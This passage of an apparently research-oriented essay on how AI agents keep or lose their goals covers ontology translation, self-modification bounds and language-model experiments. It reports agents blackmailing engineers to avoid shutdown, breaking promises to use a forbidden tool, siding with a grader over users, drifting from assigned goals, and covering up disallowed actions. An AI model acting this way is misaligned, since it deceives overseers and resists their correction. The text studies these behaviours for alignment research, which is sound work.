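With the original goal, the agent goes to the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. With the other goal, it goes to the fourth cell. This is correct if the programmer chose the third cell because it was one step from the right-hand end, and wrong if she chose it because it was two steps from the left. The method can't determine her reason, because the utility function records only that the cell was good. A better search wouldn't help, since neither model contains that information.

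De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also requires both models to have the same actions and observations, and it doesn't cover time steps of different lengths or quantities that vary continuously.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives an exact definition of a translation for another kind of model, in which an ontology describes a course of events $\xi$ by a list of numbers, one for each feature. Let $\lambda(\xi)$ be the old list and $\hat\lambda(\xi)$ the new one. A *linear ontology translation* is a linear function $\Psi$ for which

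$$\Psi\big(\hat\lambda(\xi)\big)=\lambda(\xi)$$

for every course of events. If the new model counts ordinary carbon and carbon-14 separately, $\Psi$ adds the two numbers and recovers the old count of carbon atoms. The agent can then score any plan exactly as before.

No exact translation, linear or otherwise, exists if the old description distinguishes two courses of events that the new one treats as the same. This often happens when an agent moves to a less detailed model. For example, the driver can't recover her chance of catching the train from a model that contains only average journey times.

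### When the agent keeps the old model

An agent that holds several models has an advantage over the diamond maximiser, because it still has the model that defines its goal. It can make predictions with its other models, then translate those predictions into the goal model's terms to score them. De Blanc suggests something similar, in which programmers define the goal in one model and a procedure translates it into all the others before the agent is switched on. Ten models would need nine translations, compared with 45 connections if every model had to exchange results directly with every other.

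Many of an agent's models don't need to represent its goal. A driver going to a station uses her map of the city to choose a subgoal, such as following the road round to the left. Her feel for the wheel only has to achieve that subgoal, so it doesn't need to represent the station. An agent can have many models and still have a single goal if it works out its subgoals correctly.

An agent with many models still needs a good way to translate its goal between them, and it has a problem if the model that defines the goal turns out to be badly wrong. Alignment researchers disagree about how serious this problem is.

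Dearnaley, in *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)*, argues that any AI able to do scientific research must already have the necessary skills. Chemists move between quantum theory and rules about bonds many times a day. An AI that got confused whenever it changed models, or that trusted a model far outside its region of validity, would be a poor scientist, and Dearnaley thinks such an AI couldn't improve itself enough to become extremely dangerous.

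The argument also implies that these agents will be cautious. Suppose an agent compares 100 plans that are all worth 5, using estimates with a typical error of 2. The best-looking plan will appear to be worth about 10. An agent that doesn't allow for this will keep choosing plans it has overestimated, and the problem gets worse outside a model's region of validity, where the errors are larger. A competent statistician corrects for it. Dearnaley adds that when an agent doesn't know how wrong its models are, it should expect its mistakes to have much the same effect as random actions. Random actions nearly always do harm when the situation is already good, as in a well-run city, though they might improve a very bad one.

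Dearnaley applies this to a *value learner*, an AI whose goal is to find out what people want and act on it. The agent's model of human preferences has a region of validity too. If a plan would lead to a world so unusual that the agent can't predict whether people would like it, the agent should avoid the plan or learn more first. The agent would therefore have its own reason to do alignment research. The argument doesn't extend to an AI with a fixed, hand-written utility function, which Dearnaley expects to end in disaster. Dearnaley also knew of no way to build all these abilities into a neural network alone.

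The opposing view is that an agent can be very good at moving between models and still not know what its goal means in each of them. A model *splinters* when one of its categories divides into several in a more detailed model. For example, a litre of gas becomes a litre of nitrogen or a litre of oxygen, which behave slightly differently, and experiments can show how each behaves. But when a category that people care about splinters, experiments may not settle what to do. "Person" used to be a clear enough category for most purposes. Now that we know how brains are put together, we can ask whether a chimpanzee has enough of the relevant parts to count as a person, and even a complete description of its brain wouldn't answer that question.

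On this view, having several models multiplies the problem. A single category in one model may split into several in another, and two translations of the same goal may conflict in a new case. If the agent chooses models by how few resources they use, it may also decide using the model that represents its goal worst.

Dearnaley's argument is convincing about prediction, because an agent that misjudges where a model works will get results that reveal the mistake. A wrong translation of the goal produces no such result. The diamond maximiser can make the wrong kind of diamond forever while all its predictions are correct. A value learner is better off because it can ask people what they want and treat their answers as evidence. But this helps only while it can still identify the people and what counts as their answer, and it defines both within a model it may later replace. Dearnaley's case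 therefore depends more on whether the agent has a reliable source of correction for its values than on how good a scientist it is.

### A changed choice without a changed goal

An agent with several models can also appear to change its goal when it hasn't. Suppose an agent has a rough model and an accurate one, and both estimate how well a plan would achieve the same goal:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
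|---|---|---|
| Rough model | 10 | 8 |
| Accurate model, which takes 3 more units of time | 6 | 9 |

The agent can't know the accurate scores before it runs the accurate model. But suppose it has learned from similar problems that running it improves the result by 3 on average, which is also the improvement here, since B is really worth 9 and A only 6. If a unit of time costs $c$, the accurate model is worth

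$$3-3c.$$

When each unit of time subtracts 0.5 from the payoff, running the accurate model has a net value of 1.5, so the agent runs it and chooses B. When each unit subtracts 2, the net value is −3, so the agent relies on the rough model and chooses A. The agent's choice switches when each unit subtracts 1.

The agent's goal and two models are the same in both cases, and the only change is in how much time matters. An observer who saw only the choices might mistakenly conclude that the agent used to value what B offers and now values what A offers.

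A delivery robot might have two models that agree about what will happen but score the outcomes differently. Both predict that plan A will deliver 10 parcels and break 4 of them, while plan B will deliver 9 and break none. The rough model counts all parcels delivered, so it scores A higher, by 10 to 9. The accurate model counts only those delivered intact, so it scores B higher, by 9 to 6. If the robot switches models when it is in a hurry, it pursues a different goal.

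An experimenter could tell the two agents apart by giving them the accurate predictions, so that they don't have to compute them, while keeping their time limited. The first agent would choose B, because it relied on the rough model only to save time. The robot would still choose A when hurried, because it would still count broken parcels as successes. Experiments that look for changed goals in language-model agents face the same ambiguity.

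The robot also has no consistent way to decide which model to run. Switching from A to B gains 3 by the accurate model's scoring but loses 1 by the rough model's. The value of computation depends on a single measure of how good the results are, and the robot has two. Metareasoning theory can be used to work out how an agent with one goal should use many models, but it assumes the single goal.

A robot can end up like this without anyone intending it. Its rough model might have stored scores when parcels rarely broke, so counting deliveries worked about as well as counting intact ones. Similarly, a rat that has formed a habit of pressing a lever for food keeps pressing after it no longer wants the food.

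### Small errors in agents that modify themselves

Everitt and colleagues' proof is about an agent that always finds the best action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) asked what happens if the agent is slightly imperfect in any of four ways: it may choose actions that are not quite the best, have a slightly wrong utility function, have slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or care too little about the future.

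In their model, the agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step and multiplies the value of each later step by a further factor of $\gamma$, which is less than 1. The most it can earn from any point onwards, discounted to that point, is $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.9$, this is 10. The table gives the upper bounds that Tětek and colleagues prove on the value an agent can lose from step $t$ onwards, with an error $\epsilon$ of 0.01:

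| Imperfection | Upper bound on the loss | With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choice of actions | $\min\left(\epsilon/\gamma^{t-1},\ 1/(1-\gamma)\right)$ | 0.01 at step 1, about 1 at step 45, all 10 from step 67 |
| Wrong utility function | $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ | 0.2 at every step |
| Wrong beliefs | $2/(1-\gamma)-2/(1-\gamma(1-\epsilon))$ | 1.65 at every step |

Only the first loss can grow exponentially, because an agent at step 1 gives little weight to damage in the distant future. Suppose it sets up a chain of future selves that act perfectly through step 66 and as badly as possible after that. At step 67 the agent loses everything it could still have earned, which is 10. Discounted to step 1, that loss is $10\times0.9^{66}$, or slightly less than 0.01. The plan is therefore within 0.01 of the best possible, and an agent that tolerates an error of that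 size might choose it.

An agent with a wrong utility function or wrong beliefs doesn't drift in this way if it otherwise chooses perfectly. It never makes a modification that is worse by its own slightly mistaken standard, so its loss is the same as if it couldn't modify itself.

The loss from the fourth imperfection, too little concern for the future, doesn't compound either, but it can be large from the beginning. If the right value of $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the agent uses 0.9, it can lose about 87 of a possible 100.

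These results rest on strong assumptions. The agent can make any change to itself at any time, its utility function assigns no positive or negative value to the changes themselves, and the changes have no direct effect on the world. No human operator corrects the agent. It is separate from its environment, as AIXI is, and it runs forever. The bounds describe the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues say that real agents may do better. For imperfect choice, the proof assumes that the agent is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible only at the start. If each later version were also made to meet this standard at the time it acts, the loss would never exceed $\epsilon$.

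Tětek and colleagues don't discuss agents with several models, but their distinction between slightly wrong beliefs and occasional wrong actions matters for such agents. If an agent always plans perfectly with the same rough model, its beliefs are slightly wrong, and those errors don't compound. But an agent that switches models as time becomes more or less scarce doesn't maximise by any one set of beliefs. It sometimes chooses the wrong action by the standard of its best model, and such errors can compound if the agent can also modify itself.

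The agent could reduce the danger by using its accurate model whenever it considers changing itself. The extra computation is often worthwhile. In the example with plans A and B, the accurate model improved one decision by 3. If A and B were permanent changes to the agent that affected 1,000 later decisions by the same amount, using the accurate model would gain 3,000 for the same 3 units of time. This would be worthwhile as long as each unit of time was worth less than 1,000.

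Discounting can undo this protection. With $\gamma=0.9$, losing 3 at every step from step 67 onwards counts as a loss of less than 0.03 at step 1, so the agent wouldn't spend 3 units of time to prevent it even if each unit meant losing only 0.01. The protection also requires the agent to recognise that it is changing itself. This is obvious when it rewrites its utility function, but updating its stored scores or the rule that selects its models could alter its later behaviour just as much while looking like routine learning.

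## Experiments on the goals of language-model agents

A language model contains no explicit utility function that researchers could read to check whether it has kept its goal, so they have to infer its goals from its choices. The goal usually comes from the *system prompt*, the instructions the model receives before anything else, and training may have given it other goals as well.

Suppose an agent told to maximise a fund's profit starts buying shares in wind farms. Four different explanations predict this purchase. The agent may now want lower emissions. It may still want profit and expect wind farms to do well. It may have lost track of an instruction it read 100,000 words ago. Or training may have made it want to help people, and an email from a worried shareholder triggered that goal.

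### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund to measure *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to depart from its original goal over time. The agent trades shares in a simulation where it can't pursue both profit and low emissions. It is given one of these goals. Over the next 30 simulated quarters, it receives news stories and emails arguing for the other goal, but no order to switch.

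Let $\phi$ be the share of its available budget that the agent invests in companies that suit its assigned goal. The drift score is

$$\max(0,\ \phi_{\text{baseline}}-\phi_{\text{test}}),$$

where the baseline is a run without the pressure. An agent that invests 80% of its budget correctly in the baseline and 60% under pressure scores 0.2.

With a prompt that only stated the goal of profit, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest. With the goal of low emissions, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Drift nearly disappeared when the prompt added that the assigned goal was the only one and that the agent should ignore the other. This instruction made clear how to treat the shareholders' wishes, so much of the earlier drift may have occurred because the agents understood the job differently. But the emails worked best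 when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value, so they may also have triggered a goal the agents already had.

In a harder test, the agent's main goal was low emissions, but it was told to pursue profit for a while first as a means to that end, and it had to notice when to switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept buying the right shares in all 240 runs, including some with 64 quarters of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly bought the right shares too, but it often failed to sell the wrong ones. Haiku is more likely to have overlooked a step than to have come to prefer profit, because in that case it would probably have bought the wrong shares as well.

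Arike and colleagues also asked each agent to state its goal at the end. In the runs that added pressure to the switch, GPT-4o mini usually named a goal other than its assigned one, and Sonnet never did. GPT-4o mini's drift was therefore more than a mistake in carrying out the right goal, but the answers don't show whether it had abandoned that goal or forgotten it.

To find out whether agents drift just because their instructions are far back in the context, the researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with one token repeated for the same length. Most drift scores fell sharply, so distance alone explains little of the drift. In another version, they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its past actions with random strings. Drift rose with the number of strings. Random strings serve no rival goal, so an agent that keeps producing them is probably copying its past behaviour, like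 the rat that presses a lever for food it no longer wants. The evidence for copying is only suggestive, because most correlations between the results of this test and the original drift scores were not statistically significant.

### Newer models and an inherited record

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in the same simulation, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are all now at least a year old. These newer models showed almost no drift in 30 quarters of pressure. They then took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had run for 30 quarters while drifting from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

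A new manager might reasonably treat the fund's record as evidence of what its owners want, or it might copy the record without drawing any conclusion from it. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but it suggests another for GPT-5 mini, which had trouble recovering until the prompt said explicitly that the budget to invest included the shares the fund already held. The assigned goal was the same under both prompts, so the trouble probably came from how GPT-5 mini read its instructions.

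In another test, Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt after 15 quarters, changing the goal from profit to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. No message announced the change, so the agents may not have noticed it, and their failure to switch isn't evidence of the goal protection that Omohundro and Bostrom predict. The near-zero drift under pressure isn't evidence of it either, because an agent can follow its instructions without caring whether someone changes them later.

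The same paper describes a second experiment, set in an emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, and the administration sent messages urging the agent to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models followed their instructions, and they also recovered better from GPT-4o mini's record than they had in the trading simulation. An agent that disobeyed may have been acting on a value from its training, so a high drift score here doesn't necessarily mean that its goals had changed.

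### What the model thinks its grader wants

The trading experiments test whether an agent keeps a goal during one task, but training can also change the goals a model brings to every task. In reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model might learn to do what its developers intended or to seek high scores, and its behaviour looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

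Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts implying that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. A second copy read documents that reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks that didn't mention these preferences. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy uses style $f$, its sensitivity to the grader is

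$$\Delta_f=\operatorname{logit}R(\text{grader prefers }f)-\operatorname{logit}R(\text{users prefer }f),$$

where $\operatorname{logit}R=\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$. A positive figure means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative one means that it sides with users.

They applied the method to four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model at later stages more strongly preferred the grader to users, to OpenAI's leadership and to European law. Its preference between users and leadership changed much less. The trend was weak in some tasks. In one set that combined coding with moral dilemmas, the probability that the model's preference for the grader over users had grown was only 17%.

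Another experiment put the grader in conflict with OpenAI's leadership over honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
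| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The two late copies started from the same model and differed only in the documents they had been given. If the documents changed only their beliefs, the copies behaved very differently (87% versus 9%) while having the same goal.

The difference between the early and late stages is harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues attribute it to growing *reward-seeking*, a tendency to act on beliefs about what the grader rewards, which would be a change in what the model pursues. Better memory of the documents could also explain it, because the late model mentioned them more often in its written reasoning. On ten of the task sets, it mentioned them in about 11% of its longest answers, compared with 1% for the early model. The trend towards the grader remained when the researchers compared answers of similar length. It also remained when they counted only answers that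 recalled the preferences correctly, but on those ten task sets this left at most 1.1% of the early model's answers.

The late model may also have become more confident that a grader was present. As this belief grew, an agent with the constant goal of satisfying whoever was judging it would side more with the grader. In one published example, the late model inferred that unit tests would determine its score and then broke its promise. Researchers could test this explanation by varying the signs that a grader is present while keeping the grader's preferences fixed.

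Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. For one style choice, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. These increases support the claim that the method detects reward-seeking. The result for o3, however, comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks.

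### Alignment training in unfamiliar situations

If training can make a model care more about its grader, developers would like to know whether it can also give a model good values that hold in situations it has never met. Anthropic's Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this on fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could serve its assigned goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often each one misbehaved:

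| Extra training | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising people on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice data matched the best result with far less text, although the model only talked to a user in those conversations and took no actions. The copy of the model trained on this data also did best overall on a broader audit of misbehaviour. Training on near-copies of the test improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits.

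An agent that behaves well only in familiar dilemmas may have learned to recognise them without its goals changing elsewhere. The success of the advice data is better evidence of a general change, but that change might not be in the model's goals. The model may instead have learned to notice when an option amounts to blackmail, which would change how it understands the situation.

Other results suggest that a model's goals may be hard to separate from its beliefs about who it is. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though few if any of the stories involved blackmail. In a dilemma about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers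 think the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acted as it expected a fictional AI to act. It may also have learned good values mainly for the character called Claude, which would mean that context triggered different goals.

Some models reasoned that being shut down would prevent them from pursuing their assigned goal, then chose blackmail to stop it. Their written reasoning closely follows Bostrom's goal-preservation argument, but a model imitating a fictional AI could write the same lines. Bostrom's argument also doesn't explain why an agent's name would affect its behavior. The blackmail therefore doesn't show that the models protect their goals in the way the theory describes, and the fall in blackmail after training doesn't show that they have stopped protecting them.

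Good behaviour in tests has not always carried over to other situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues report that it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey writes that investigating such incidents often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" or which features of the context drove its decision. Behaviour alone seldom answers either question, so Anthropic's researchers also examine the model's internal activity.

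### The same goal with more reasoning

A bounded agent with a fixed goal can choose differently when it has more computation. Menon and colleagues' experiments allow a rough comparison, because they ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without extended reasoning, under the same instructions. Extended reasoning changed the models' choices, but not in a consistent direction. With it, Sonnet detected the rewritten system prompt and usually adopted the new goal. When a user's message contradicted the system prompt, Sonnet followed the system prompt more often with extended reasoning, but Gemini did not. Under pressure in the emergency room, Sonnet drifted only with extended reasoning, and Gemini drifted only without it.

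More reasoning might help an agent remember its instructions, understand its situation or consider values that conflict with its orders. The last could explain Sonnet's behaviour in the emergency room, where thinking more about dying patients might make an agent less willing to rank them by insurance. Chance could also explain it, since each experiment there had only five runs.

*Claw-Eval* (2026) varied reasoning more directly by running the same 161 tasks at three reasoning budgets. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in all three attempts on 32% of tasks at the low budget and 56% at the high budget, where it used its tools about twice as often. GPT-5.4 also used its tools more, but its success rate rose only from 58% to 60%. Longer reasoning can even lower accuracy. *Brief Is Better* (2026) tested small models on 200 tasks that required choosing the right software function. Across six budgets from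 0 to 512 tokens, accuracy did not rise steadily, and nearly nine in ten of the solvable tasks needed at most 32 tokens of reasoning.

These two studies measured success, which is weak evidence about goals, because an agent that fails at a low budget may have misunderstood the task, run out of steps or pursued something else. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) examines goals more directly by comparing a model's answers with those that would maximise a fixed value function. It proposes that longer reasoning brings the two closer together, with diminishing returns. But if an agent pursued a different goal when hurried, this comparison would count it as merely irrational.

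### Separating a new goal from a new model

None of these experiments can show whether an agent short on computation has changed its goal or only switched to a rougher model. To find out, an experimenter would have to control which model the agent uses.

Suppose an agent must deliver as many intact parcels as possible in a city. The city is invented so that the agent can't rely on what it knows about real ones. The agent has a rough simulator and an accurate one, and both predict how many parcels a plan will deliver and how many of those will break. Plan B delivers 80 parcels, all intact. Plan A delivers 100, and the experimenter varies the number that break. An agent that counts only intact parcels should choose A if fewer than 20 break and B if more than 20 break. An agent that gives a breakage half as much weight would switch from A to B at 40, and one that counts every delivery would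 never switch. The switching point therefore measures how much the agent cares about breakages.

The experimenter first fixes the model. She gives the agent one simulator's predictions, turns the other simulator off, and varies how much time or reasoning the agent has. Then she does the reverse, keeping the budget fixed and changing which simulator supplies the predictions. The explanations predict different results:

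| Explanation | Simulator fixed, budget varies | Budget fixed, simulator varies |
|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps its goal and uses the rough simulator only to save time | Switches at 20 throughout | Switches at 20 with both |
| Its goal changes when it is in a hurry | Switching point moves | Same switching point with both |
| Its goal depends on which simulator it uses | Switching point stays put | Different switching points |
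| It loses track of its goal when it is in a hurry | Switching point moves, but a reminder of the goal restores it | Same switching point with both |

The predictions in these trials would have to be exactly right, and the agent would have to know that. Otherwise it could reasonably distrust the rough simulator's breakage figures, and its switching point would move for reasons unrelated to its goal. A very small budget might also leave the agent unable to do the subtraction. The experimenter could check this by asking it, under the same budget, which plan delivers more intact parcels. If it answers correctly but still chooses the other plan, poor arithmetic isn't the cause.

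She could also repeat the trials with the same numbers but a different description, presenting the job as charity work or a game, or giving the agent another name. Vafa and colleagues' probe tests whether a network treats equivalent situations alike when it makes predictions, and these trials would apply the same idea to goals. If the switching point changed with the description, that would suggest that context triggers different goals.

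In a final round, the agent would choose its own simulator, and the more accurate one would take longer to run. If the agent's choices between plans change with its time budget only in this round, it has switched models but kept the same goal.
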